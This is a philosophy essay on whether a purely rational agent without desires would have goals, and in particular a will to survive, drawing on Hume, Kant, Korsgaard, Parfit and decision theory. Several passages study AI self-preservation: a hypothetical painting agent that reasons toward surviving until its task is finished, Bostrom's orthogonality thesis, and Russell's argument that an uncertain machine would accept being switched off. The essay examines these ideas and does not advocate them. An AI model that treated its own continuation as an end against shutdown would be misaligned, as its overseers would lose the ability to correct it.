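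Whether Hume would accept premise 1, that having a goal means caring how things turn out, depends on what counts as caring. He agrees that every end depends on some passion. But if a passion can be so calm that we know it mainly by what it makes us do, then an agent can have an end without feeling anything like the fear and relief of the mother waiting for her child's test results.

On Hume's view, a mind without any passions would have no ends. This is close to the strong version of the claim about the purely rational agent, but Hume's reason is different. The agent lacks ends because it lacks every passion, not just the love of life. If we gave it kindness to children but no love of life, it would have an end and would start looking for means to it.

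### Direction of fit

Philosophers today usually defend Hume's view without his theory of ideas. The most influential defence is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). On this theory, a person has a motivating reason to do something when they desire some outcome and believe that doing it would bring that outcome about. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep her dry. This explanation of her action requires both the desire and the belief.

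Smith's argument relies on a difference in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit our desires. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes Smith's attempt to explain this without the metaphor: a belief that p tends to go out of existence when one perceives that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes one to bring it about that p. Suppose I believe there is milk in the fridge and also want there to be. If I open the door and see none, I stop believing there is milk, but I still want some, so I go to the shop.

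The argument then takes three steps:

1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

If all three are true, nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. But "desire" here means only a state that lasts when the world fails to match it and that disposes its owner to change the world. It requires no pleasure, longing or bodily need, so an agent without feelings or biological drives could still have desires. Anyone who uses Smith's argument to show that a purely rational agent has no goals must therefore show that it lacks such states, not just that it lacks feelings. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, thinks we should define the two directions of fit in normative terms instead, which would make it harder to infer desires from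 how a system tends to behave.

The main objection is to the third step. A single state could perhaps both fit the world and move us to change it, as moral beliefs seem to do. Smith replies that such a state would be incoherent, because it would tend both to disappear and to endure when the person perceives that not-p. But Richard Holton points out in his lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that someone who believes racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The belief can coherently respond to evidence about whether racism is wrong and move the person to reduce it. Smith can still say that admitting such states gives us no explanatory advantage, but that is an appeal to simplicity, and it leaves open the view he set out to refute.

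In later work, Smith added an argument from depression. Severely depressed people may still think they ought to help a friend after losing all motivation to do it. If the moral belief itself supplied the motivation, they could not have the belief without being motivated. Bromwich replies that Smith assumes depression leaves the belief intact. Clinical studies find that depression also affects how people think, so a depressed person who says "I ought to help" may not fully believe it.

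Bromwich goes further and argues that every belief can motivate. She imagines a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. Yet Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks if she knew this, does not infer that any marine turtles are at risk, and isn't surprised to read that flatbacks are doing well. She hardly seems to believe it. The example makes a good case that believing something involves being disposed to act as if it were true. But a Humean can answer that Margot would nod only if she also wanted to answer honestly, and Bromwich stipulates that Margot has no wish to be dishonest. The turtle belief seems to determine which answer is honest without making her want to give it.

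Philip Pettit argued in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had missed the central issue and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour. Smith's argument certainly does not establish premise 3. Smith argues that a desire is present whenever someone has a motivating reason, but a Kantian could agree and add that reason sometimes produces the desire.

To rule that out, Humeans need a further claim, which Neil Sinhababu makes explicit. His version of the theory has two parts. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental states beyond a desire and a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change our desires only if a desire is already among its premises. For example, I can reason to wanting exercise if I want health and believe that exercise brings it, but not from that belief alone.

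Sinhababu's second claim fits the painting agent well. Because the agent already wants the painting restored, it can reason from that desire to a desire to survive until the work is finished. An agent with no desires to start from could also believe that the work needs supervision, yet not come to want anything as a result. The modern case for premise 3 therefore rests much more on this second claim than on direction of fit, and this is the claim Hume's opponents reject.

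### The man in the burning hotel

"Humean" is now the usual name for the view that all practical reasoning is about means, but Hume himself may not have held it. Millgram thinks he denied that there is any practical reasoning, even about means, and Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard also read him as a sceptic.

Millgram's evidence is the two arguments in the *Treatise*. If reasoning only establishes truths, and truths can neither support nor oppose a passion, then the truth that something is a means to my end gives me no reason to do it. Defenders of the traditional reading emphasise that Hume said reason *alone* cannot move us, which might mean only that reasoning about means needs a desire to start from. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so needing a starting point would not set practical reasoning apart. Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions also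 fits the traditional reading badly, because if reason could require anyone who wants the end to take the means, the slave would be giving orders to its masters.

Suppose I want a persimmon and conclude that there is one on top of the refrigerator. I have no competing desires, but I do not come to want to fetch it. On Millgram's reading of Hume, I have made no mistake. Most people are built so that wanting the fruit and knowing where it is will make them want to get it. Animals built this way probably do better than animals that aren't, but being built differently is not a failure of reason.

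Other scholars dispute the sceptical reading. Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the view that Hume gave reason one practical job, which is to find means to ends it does not set. Kieran Setiya also objects to the sceptical reading, and Persu compares Setiya's essay with Hampton's on this question in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*. Kong argues in *Hume and practical reason* that the sceptics rely on Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be, and that Hume's own account concerns how people express and evaluate character and values in social life. *Humean Rationality* (2025) finds normative elements in Hume that go beyond choosing means. Peter Millican warns in *Hume's Ethics* (2023) against inferring moral scepticism from Hume's remark that reason is "perfectly inert," because Hume gives reason a major role in working out moral principles.

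John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel is a useful test for these readings. The man intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill instead of escaping. He has no false beliefs, so he is not unreasonable by the standard in the *Treatise*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hume must say either that the case is impossible or that the man is not irrational.

People do fail to take means they know to be necessary to their ends, and Korsgaard mentions rage, depression and grief among the things that can cause this. A grieving widower may want to keep his house, know that he will lose it unless he opens his post, and still leave the letters on the mat. Hume might say that the case of the man on the sill is impossible, because a man who really wanted to live would go. He does write that our passions yield to reason "without any opposition" once we see that our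 means are insufficient, but that remark is about giving up means that will not work, whereas the man on the sill fails to take one that will.

The other option is to accept that the man makes no mistake in reasoning. The sceptical Hume can say this consistently, but it seems wrong about the man. The *Treatise* also goes wrong in the opposite direction. A driver who wants to reach Memphis may stay on a road that he wrongly believes will take him there. His belief is false, which is all that Hume could criticise, but his plan is coherent. False belief and instrumental irrationality are different faults, and Hume's account recognises only the first.

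These objections to what Hume said in the *Treatise* do not show that he meant something else. Millgram reports that the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon found the sceptical view so implausible that he doubted Hume could have taken it seriously. Millgram thinks that interpreting people so charitably prevents us from learning from anyone who really disagrees with us. He allows that Hume may have changed his mind. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume withdrew the claim that ideas of the same object differ only in vividness, and the passage about exercise and health in the later *Enquiry* seems much closer to the traditional reading.

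The dispute affects what we should expect of an agent that reasons perfectly and has an end. On the traditional reading, rationality requires the agent to take the means to that end. On the sceptical reading, it could want the painting restored, know that it only has to pay the conservator, and still keep its money without any fault in its reasoning. Its constitution would have to supply the disposition to take the means as well as the end. Reason cannot produce a wish to live on either reading, so premise 3 does not depend on which is right.

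The hotel example is more awkward for people who want to keep premise 3 and also call the man irrational. They accept that reason requires him, whatever his desires, to take the necessary means to his end or give up the end. Opponents of desire-based theories ask why there should not be other such requirements. Stephen Finlay argues in *Against All Reason?* that there isn't even one. He holds that a genuine requirement must be reasonable to expect of people and possible to violate, and he finds no version of the instrumental requirement that is both. Korsgaard instead argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless principles also direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, we can call the man on the windowsill irrational only if reason sets some ends as well.

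## Whether reason can supply ends of its own

Korsgaard's claim about the man on the windowsill belongs to a tradition, going back to Kant, that gives reason a larger role than Hume did. If reason can supply ends, a purely rational agent could have goals without any drives. The effect on the argument for a will to persist depends on which ends reason supplies. If reason supplies every agent with the end of continuing to exist, premise 3 is false. If it supplies only other ends, such as keeping promises or relieving pain, premise 3 is still true, but the agent has goals anyway, so premise 1 or premise 2 must be false.

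### Korsgaard on means and ends

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives from categorical ones. A hypothetical imperative prescribes a means to an end you have. If you intend to go to law school, you ought to take the admission test, but if you drop the plan, the imperative no longer applies to you. A categorical imperative, such as one to help someone who is drowning nearby, applies whatever your ends are. Kant worked hard to justify categorical imperatives, but he thought hypothetical ones needed "no special discussion," because whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it.

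Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that Hume moved too quickly in his example of the man who exercises for his health. The man may want to exercise because he wants to be healthy, but on Korsgaard's view that desire gives him no reason to exercise unless he has made health his end. If he had a duty to look after himself, he would have a reason to exercise even if he didn't care about his health. And if he had no reason to make health his end, he would have no reason to exercise for its sake.

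In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard turned this into a dilemma for Humeans. If a person's end is whatever they in fact pursue, nobody can fail to take the means to their ends, because anything they do shows what their end was. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares a requirement like this to the king in *The Little Prince*, who will command the sun to set only at the time it sets anyway. To make failure possible, Humeans have to distinguish what people really want from what they do. The man in the burning hotel really wants to live, even though he is sitting there singing. But then Humeans must also say that he ought to do what he really wants, which is no longer a requirement about means.

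Hubin accepts that Humeans rely on more than a principle about means, but he denies that our ultimate ends need any backing from reason. He models his view on H. L. A. Hart's theory of law. An order is legally valid because of a statute, and the statute is valid because it satisfies the society's basic rule for recognising laws. The basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People just accept it, and asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length. Hubin thinks that what an agent ultimately values is likewise a brute fact, and that calling an action rationally advisable for someone means only that it serves what they value.

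Hubin admits that advice of this kind has limited authority. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against what he counts as their reasons. A Kantian can reply that Hubin is no longer saying what anyone should do, only describing which actions lead to which outcomes.

Even if that reply succeeds, it doesn't show that reason supplies ends. A sceptic can agree that reason can't require means without requiring ends, and conclude that it requires neither, as Hume did on the sceptical reading. Korsgaard's argument also doesn't establish which ends reason would require.

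Korsgaard argues that willing an end means committing yourself to it, which involves seeing the end as good in some way. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that choosing is more than being moved by a desire. But people sometimes choose things they see nothing good in, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace uses such cases against Korsgaard. Someone might decide to ring a former partner at two in the morning even though they think it's an entirely bad idea. If they then refuse to look for their phone, they are as incoherent as the man on the windowsill, although they never saw anything good in making the call.

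### Nagel's motivated desires

Philippa Foot explained an argument from Nagel's *The possibility of altruism* (1970) using the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He isn't hungry now, so hunger can't be his motive. Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. Nagel agrees that the shopper wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but thinks this is true merely because the prospect of hunger moves him to shop. The desire need not have helped produce the decision. The man may have realised that he would be hungry, seen this as a reason to buy food, and wanted to buy food as a result.

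If Nagel is right, Sinhababu is wrong that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. Nagel then extends the argument from prudence to altruism. He argues that I have to take other people's interests into account because I am only one person among others, just as I have to take my future interests into account because the present is only one time among others.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden thinks this influential argument is a bad one. Nagel reasons that if "he wants to avoid hunger" follows from "he shops because he believes it will prevent hunger," then the desire is merely implied by the action and did nothing to cause it. But one statement can follow from another and still describe a real cause. If a man is sunburnt, it follows that he has been in the sun, and the sun did burn him. Likewise, "he shops in order to prevent hunger" may be true only because a desire helped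 cause the shopping. Pigden concludes that Nagel has at most refuted one poor argument for the Humean view, and only if our ordinary idea of desire is not a causal one.

Nagel's defenders can take the weaker position that they don't have to prove no earlier desire was at work, as long as Humeans can't prove that there was one. The shopper is a poor test of whether an earlier desire was involved, because most people have cared about their own comfort for as long as they can remember. A purely rational agent would be a much better test, but there are none available to observe.

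Nagel also described an option he did not take. According to *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, one can accept that all motivation involves desire but deny that desires are simply given to us before we reason. Warren Quinn, Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon have all come to think that desires are open to rational assessment. On this view, a person who wants to count blades of grass could be open to criticism for wanting to.

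### Indifference to future Tuesdays

On a value-based theory of reasons, some ends give us reasons because they are worth pursuing, whether or not we want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a desire-based theory using the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He ought to press the button on a desire-based theory, but presumably ought not to on a value-based one, even though pressing it would be coherent.

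Humeans can say that the madman is wicked or dangerous but not irrational. Derek Parfit's best-known case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder for them because the man in it harms only himself. He cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows all along that it will hurt him and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. His preference seems irrational, but it isn't by Hume's standard, because he has no false beliefs and makes no mistake about means.

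Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out that defence and replies to it. Street points out that if his preferences change at midnight, he is in conflict with himself, because on Monday he plans an agonising Tuesday and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. She therefore also considers a man, Indy, who stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Once a week Indy becomes detached from his pain, rather as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so it isn't obviously irrational for him to schedule his pain for then.

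The reply is that Indy has an ordinary preference for having pain when it will bother him least. He could be locked in a dungeon with no calendar, notice that he had stopped minding pain, and work out that it must be Tuesday. To test whether he is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, we should offer him a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. He can have intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he still minds the pain, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while if he chose Tuesday, he would no longer look reasonable.

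The second choice seems mad to me, and probably will to most readers, though a Humean can still call it merely very strange. But even if the man is irrational, his fault may be that he makes an arbitrary exception, since he minds pain on the other six days. An agent who never minded pain would not have that fault. To show that reason supplies an end to an agent with no concerns at all, a value-based theorist needs the stronger claim that pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it, even those who have never minded it. Parfit accepted this claim, but the Tuesday case doesn't prove it.

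If there are such reasons, they need not be reasons to bring about outcomes. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of respecting someone's privacy. I knock before entering your room because knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to in that situation, not as a means of producing a state of affairs in which your privacy has been respected. An agent that recognised what deserves respect could therefore have things to do without first having an outcome to aim at.

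### Aims that come with acting

Constitutivists look for ends in what it is to act. A house that cannot shelter anyone is a bad house, whatever its builder happened to want, because sheltering people is part of what a house is for. If action has standards of this kind, then anyone who acts is subject to them. Korsgaard finds such an argument in Kant:

1. An agent deciding what to do has to regard its will as free, which means that nothing outside the will determines it.
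2. A will is a kind of cause, and every cause works according to some law.
3. Since the will's law can't come from outside, the will must give itself its own law.
4. The only law that doesn't depend on some further condition is to act on principles fit to be laws for every rational being.

Korsgaard supports step 1 with a thought experiment in which a device in your brain controls everything you think today. You decide to work, realise that the device must have made you decide this, and rebel by going shopping instead. Then you realise that the device must have caused your rebellion too. Trying to outguess it will never help you decide, so you have to make up your mind as if you were free.

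On this account, the principle of taking the means to your ends and the moral principle are both part of acting. Taking the means makes an action effective, and following a law you have chosen makes it your own. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* mentions Korsgaard's example of Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma Woodhouse run her life and so doesn't act autonomously. But Korsgaard admits that Kant still had to prove that the laws we ought to give ourselves are ones we would accept for anyone in our position.

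J. David Velleman proposes a more modest aim. He thinks people who act are always trying to make sense of what they are doing. If you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly can't think why, you will probably stop until you remember. This aim works in the background, alongside our other motives, and leads us to do what we can explain to ourselves.

David Enoch's objection to all such theories is that one could decline to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent," a being very much like an agent but without the aims that constitutivists say are part of agency. When someone tells the shmagent that it can't count as acting unless it aims at, say, governing itself, it replies that it is happy not to count. In the same way, the rules of chess govern how to play without requiring anyone to play. Foot had raised a similar worry about etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about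 them but don't necessarily give those people a reason to comply.

Some constitutivists answer that nobody can opt out of agency, because asking for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do. Enoch objects that having no choice about playing a game doesn't give you a reason to try to win it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that people have greatly overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* makes what seems to me the best reply, that being an agent could give you reasons to act even if you had no reason to be an agent. Similarly, being a parent gives people reasons to look after their children even if they had no good reason to become parents.

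Enoch's objection is about whether the aims of agency have any authority over us. Whether a purely rational agent has goals depends only on whether it has those aims, and if constitutivists are right, anything that acts has them. It is less clear whether something with flawless reasoning and no inclinations would act at all. Kant briefly imagines a creature whose instincts look after it so well that its reason has nothing to do but contemplate its good fortune. Korsgaard doubts that such a creature could appreciate its fortune without some grasp of practical reason. Still, a mind that only worked out what is true might be a shmagent, highly intelligent but without aims. Constitutivism allows for such a mind and implies only that we should not call it an agent.

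The aims would also give such an agent fairly little to do. Korsgaard describes the two principles as ways of deriving imperatives "from our situations and our desires," and an agent without desires would have only its situation to derive them from. That could sometimes be enough. For example, if it has to say something and lying is wrong, it has to tell the truth. Velleman's aim would give it less to do, because an agent with no other motives has very little about itself to make sense of.

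### Whether reason would tell an agent to survive

Kant thought we have a duty to stay alive. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a man who is so wretched that he longs for death, but who preserves his life out of duty, without loving it. If Kant is right, an agent without love of life could still have survival as an end, and premise 3 is false.

But Kant did not think the duty to stay alive always comes first. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he imagines a ruler who threatens a man with immediate execution unless he gives false evidence against someone honourable. However much the man loves life, Kant says, he will admit that he could refuse. Korsgaard writes in *The Sources of Normativity* that morality can call for us to sacrifice our lives. The duty to stay alive is one of several, and the duty not to give false evidence doesn't derive from it.

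Korsgaard's second defence of the instrumental principle comes closer to requiring self-preservation. If timidity, idleness or depression always diverts me from my ends, Korsgaard argues, then I have no will of my own, and "I, considered as an agent, do not exist." This means existence as an agent, not biological survival. A woman who gives up her place in a lifeboat may be fully an agent until she drowns. Critics also object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that only repeated failures would threaten my agency, so the argument doesn't explain why I should take the means to my ends on any particular occasion.

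Korsgaard also argues that valuing our own ends commits us to the value of the agent who chose them, which might seem to give every agent a reason to protect itself. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* reports Andrea Sangiovanni's objection that our reasons for affirming something good are distinct from our views about what valuing it consists in. I may need to be a valuer to value a friend's recovery, but what I value is the recovery. Even if agents have value, respecting it might mean honouring their choices rather than keeping those agents in existence as long as possible.

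On Nagel's account of prudence, the shopper has a reason to provide for tomorrow because he will be hungry then, but he doesn't obviously have a reason to stay alive until then. An agent that will never be hungry, cold or disappointed has few future interests to provide for. On a value-based theory, whether an agent has a reason to survive depends on what is valuable. If pleasure is good, an agent that can enjoy itself has a reason to continue. If beautiful paintings are good, even an agent that feels nothing has a reason to restore them, and to survive for as long as the work takes.

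Apart from Kant's duty, these theories could give a purely rational agent ends without making survival one of them. Premise 3 would then be true, but the conclusion would still be false. Defending the argument requires rejecting all of these theories or showing independently that a being with no stake in its own existence cannot have ends.

### Whether reason would move it

An agent might know that something is worth doing and still not do it. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains, who knows that it is wrong to eat them and doesn't care. Philosophers who side with Nagel say that she can't be fully rational, because being rational includes responding to such facts. Pigden thinks this is cheating, because it settles the argument by definition. The same problem arises for the purely rational agent. We have stipulated that it reasons flawlessly, but the two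 sides dispute whether flawless reasoning includes being moved by reasons.

Kant himself was troubled by this. In the *Groundwork*, he says we cannot see how a mere thought, with nothing sensory in it, could make us take pleasure in doing our duty. In a later work he allows that the most rational being in the world might still need incentives from its inclinations, and could calculate superbly how to satisfy them without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to see a special problem about morality, because we need to explain just as much how anyone is moved to take the means to an end. But she agrees that reason has to work on our feelings, by making an action "appear attractive, worth doing," and says that how it does so needs more study. A purely rational agent has no feelings for reason to work on, except any that reason itself produces.

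Kant described a holy will, such as God's, as having no inclinations. It always does what it recognises through reason as good, and needs no commands because nothing tempts it to do otherwise. This is probably the nearest thing in Kant to a purely rational agent, and it does act. But he also insisted that we cannot explain how pure reason moves any being to act, so the example illustrates his belief that reason alone can move an agent but does not prove it.

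Suppose an engineer builds a machine to work out what is worth doing and to act on its conclusions. A Kantian could say that reason moves this machine. A Humean would say that the engineer has given it a standing desire to do whatever is worth doing, so it is not purely rational. They disagree about how to describe the machine, but both can agree that it has goals and that the engineer did not have to give it a will to persist.

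### Intelligence and final goals

Writers on artificial intelligence often assume that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the orthogonality thesis and uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superintelligent machine might, for instance, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis has some small exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

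The thesis sounds like Hume, and Bostrom says that it can draw support from him. If beliefs never motivate by themselves, then no discovery, however profound, will make the machine stop counting sand. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

- The machine might have a standing desire so strong that it outweighs whatever motivation its beliefs produce.
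- It might become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- It might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, and pursue its goal all the same.

Bostrom declines to say whether Parfit's man is irrational, because his thesis requires only that the man need not be stupid. The thesis is about intelligence, whereas Kant and Parfit were writing about rationality in a richer sense, so it doesn't show that reason sets no ends. It also doesn't show that an intelligent system must have an end, since it only concerns which goals could go with which levels of intelligence.

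Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object to defining intelligence so narrowly that a machine could qualify by finding brilliant means to pointless ends. They think machines ought to reason about what their ends should be. They are partly responding to Stuart Russell, who wants machines to work out what people want instead of pursuing fixed objectives. They reply that what people want is not always good, and that a machine should be able to judge this for itself. They don't ask for Kantian autonomy, which they say machines lack and may never have.

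Part of this disagreement is over the word "intelligent." Bostrom could accept Wright and Sparks's use of the word and still worry about a machine that is merely very good at getting sand counted. Wright and Sparks are also recommending a way to design machines, which would hardly be needed if every clever machine questioned its ends anyway. Other critics of the orthogonality thesis do expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what is worth pursuing, much as it would discover mathematical truths, and to change its goals accordingly. For that to happen, there must be truths about what is worth pursuing, the machine's reasoning must be able to find them, and finding them must motivate it.

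A machine that questioned its ends would not necessarily try to preserve itself. In Russell's proposal, a machine that is unsure what people want has an incentive to let them switch it off, because they may know something about its objectives that it doesn't. Wright and Sparks agree that this uncertainty is essential, and they think a machine that reflected on its reasons would have the right kind.

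## What total indifference would be

If the engineer leaves out the standing desire to do whatever is worth doing, and Hume is right that reason sets no ends, the agent reasons flawlessly but has no ends. Decision theory can describe such an agent exactly, as one that is indifferent between all outcomes, so we can check whether it could be rational and what it would do.

### Ranking everything equally

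The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The painting agent applied this theory when it multiplied an 80% chance by 100 points. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers can describe an agent's preferences. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and proposed four axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises.

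An agent that is indifferent between any two lotteries satisfies all four:

- **Completeness:** the agent must prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. This agent is always indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. For this agent, every lottery is at least as good as every other.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Here, every mixture is.
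- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not change how they compare. They were equal before the mixing and they are equal after it.

A totally indifferent agent has a constant utility function. If every outcome is worth c, then a lottery with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is worth p₁c + p₂c + … = c, because the probabilities add up to 1. The size of c makes no difference because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so an agent that assigns every outcome a utility of a million has the same preferences as one that assigns every outcome zero.

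Suppose the painting agent comes to value a damaged painting at 100 points, the same as a restored one. Paying the conservator is now worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100 points. Keeping the money or burning it is also worth 100 points. Every act is optimal, so under the theory the agent may choose any of them and has no reason to prefer one.

Total indifference is therefore consistent, and an agent can't escape it by reasoning about means. This supports the strong version of the claim, because an agent could be rational by this standard and have no goals. But the argument doesn't rely on the agent lacking a will to persist. A single preference between two outcomes would end total indifference, and that preference could as easily be for restored paintings as for the agent's own survival.

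An agent that ranks all outcomes equally has no more reason to shut down than to carry on, and no reason to seek or avoid power. Its behavior will depend on how it breaks ties, which its preferences don't determine. So the result also fails to support the usual expectation, held by the forum contributor schopenhauer1, that such an agent would shut itself down.

Leonard Savage's version of the theory excludes total indifference. *Savage's subjective expected utility model* lists an axiom called non-triviality, which requires the agent to prefer at least one act to another. Savage needed it because he worked out an agent's probabilities from its preferences. If I want a prize and would rather stake it on rain than on sunshine, I must think rain is more likely. Someone who didn't care about any prize could still expect rain, but their preferences wouldn't show it. The axiom allows Savage to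 measure beliefs and doesn't prove that rational agents must want something.

Instead of being indifferent between two outcomes, an agent might have no view about how they compare, which would violate completeness. Suppose I can't say whether a career in law would be better for me than a career in music. Adding €100 to the law salary might not settle it, though it should make me prefer law if I thought the two were exactly equal and wanted money. A mind that only worked out what is true might have no view about how any outcomes compare, rather than ranking them all equally.

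Even a tiny preference is also enough to end total indifference. If the agent gives a restored painting 100.001 points and a damaged one 100, paying the conservator is worth 100.0008 points and keeping the money is worth 100. The agent will spend all €5,000, as it did when the scores were 100 and 0. An agent with one very slight preference and no others would pursue it as far as it could, because a desire is weak only relative to competing desires. People who barely care about a painting stay at home because they also care about their money, comfort or afternoon.

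### Behaviour that fits any goal

An agent that ranks everything equally still has to do something, even if it only stands still. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses a twitching creature to illustrate a result in the opposite direction from the last one: any behaviour maximises expected utility, given some utility function. One such function gives 1 point to the whole history of what the creature does and 0 to every other possible history, so the creature gets the maximum score by twitching as it does.

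The function must score whole histories, not individual twitches. If each twitch earned a point, the creature could do better by finding food and shelter, living longer and twitching more. Wanting to twitch as much as possible would thus give it a use for survival that a creature that merely twitches doesn't have.

If every possible behaviour is coherent, then coherence does not require an agent to be goal-directed, unless we define "goal-directed" so loosely that everything is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with discussing this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that even if an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the utility function we derive from them need not represent what the agent actually desires.

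Behaviour leaves the question even more open than this suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which records what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all its biases and mistakes. Take a man who walks to the bakery every morning. Their proof allows at least three explanations:

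- He wants nothing, and his planner sends him to the bakery whatever he wants.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and his planner chooses well.
- He wants to do anything else, and his planner makes the worst choice every time.

The last two are ridiculous as accounts of a man buying bread, but all three predict the same walk. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the ridiculous explanations by preferring simpler ones, because the ridiculous ones are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases takes much longer to write down. To choose it, we need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which we can't get from observation alone.

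Formal rationality neither guarantees goals nor rules them out. A constant utility function fits even a busy agent, since it makes every act optimal, and a utility function with strong preferences can fit an agent that only twitches. Anyone who claims that a purely rational agent would or would not have goals needs further evidence about the agent.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) try to make the question less trivial. Following Dennett's test of useful prediction, they ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They also define goals by effects, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese, and exclude the system's own movements. Otherwise any system that acts predictably would count as fully goal-directed just for acting as it does.

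In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible score for one choice between two directions. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. If we suppose that the mouse is indifferent to cheese, we can predict only random movement, so our predictions are never better than guessing.

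This is a sensible way to look for goals, but a low score doesn't prove that the mouse has none. It may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and describe their measure as the evidence that certain variables provide about a system's goals. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the mouse wants to live.

Another reply to Shah is that agents are under pressure to become coherent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with, three pennies poorer. Anyone who wants to keep their pennies therefore has a reason to put their preferences in order. But this gives a totally indifferent agent no reason to do anything, because even if a trader took everything it owned, it would be no worse off by its own ranking. Pressure can also come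 from outside the agent. If engineers keep only the systems that get results, the surviving systems will tend to pursue results, but this is because the engineers want results.

### Three readings of "indifferent to its goal"

The weak version of the claim is about an agent that has a goal but is indifferent to whether it is achieved. Whether this makes sense depends on the kind of indifference.

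If indifference means having no preference, the claim contradicts itself for any agent whose goal is an outcome it prefers. The painting agent can't prefer a restored painting to a damaged one and also rank the two equally. Apparent counterexamples usually involve two different ends. A surveyor may be indifferent to whether a road gets built and still measure the route carefully, because the surveyor's end is an accurate survey, or the fee. Weber's value-rational agents may seem indifferent to results because they do their duty whatever its prospects of success, but their end is doing their duty, and they are not indifferent to that.

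A thermostat is set to bring about a temperature without preferring it, but it isn't indifferent. Being indifferent between 20 degrees and 10 degrees would mean ranking them equally, and a thermostat doesn't rank them at all. It therefore doesn't show how an indifferent agent could avoid the contradiction. Anyone who defends the weak version by pointing to such mechanisms also gives up the idea of an agent that reasons about which outcome to choose.

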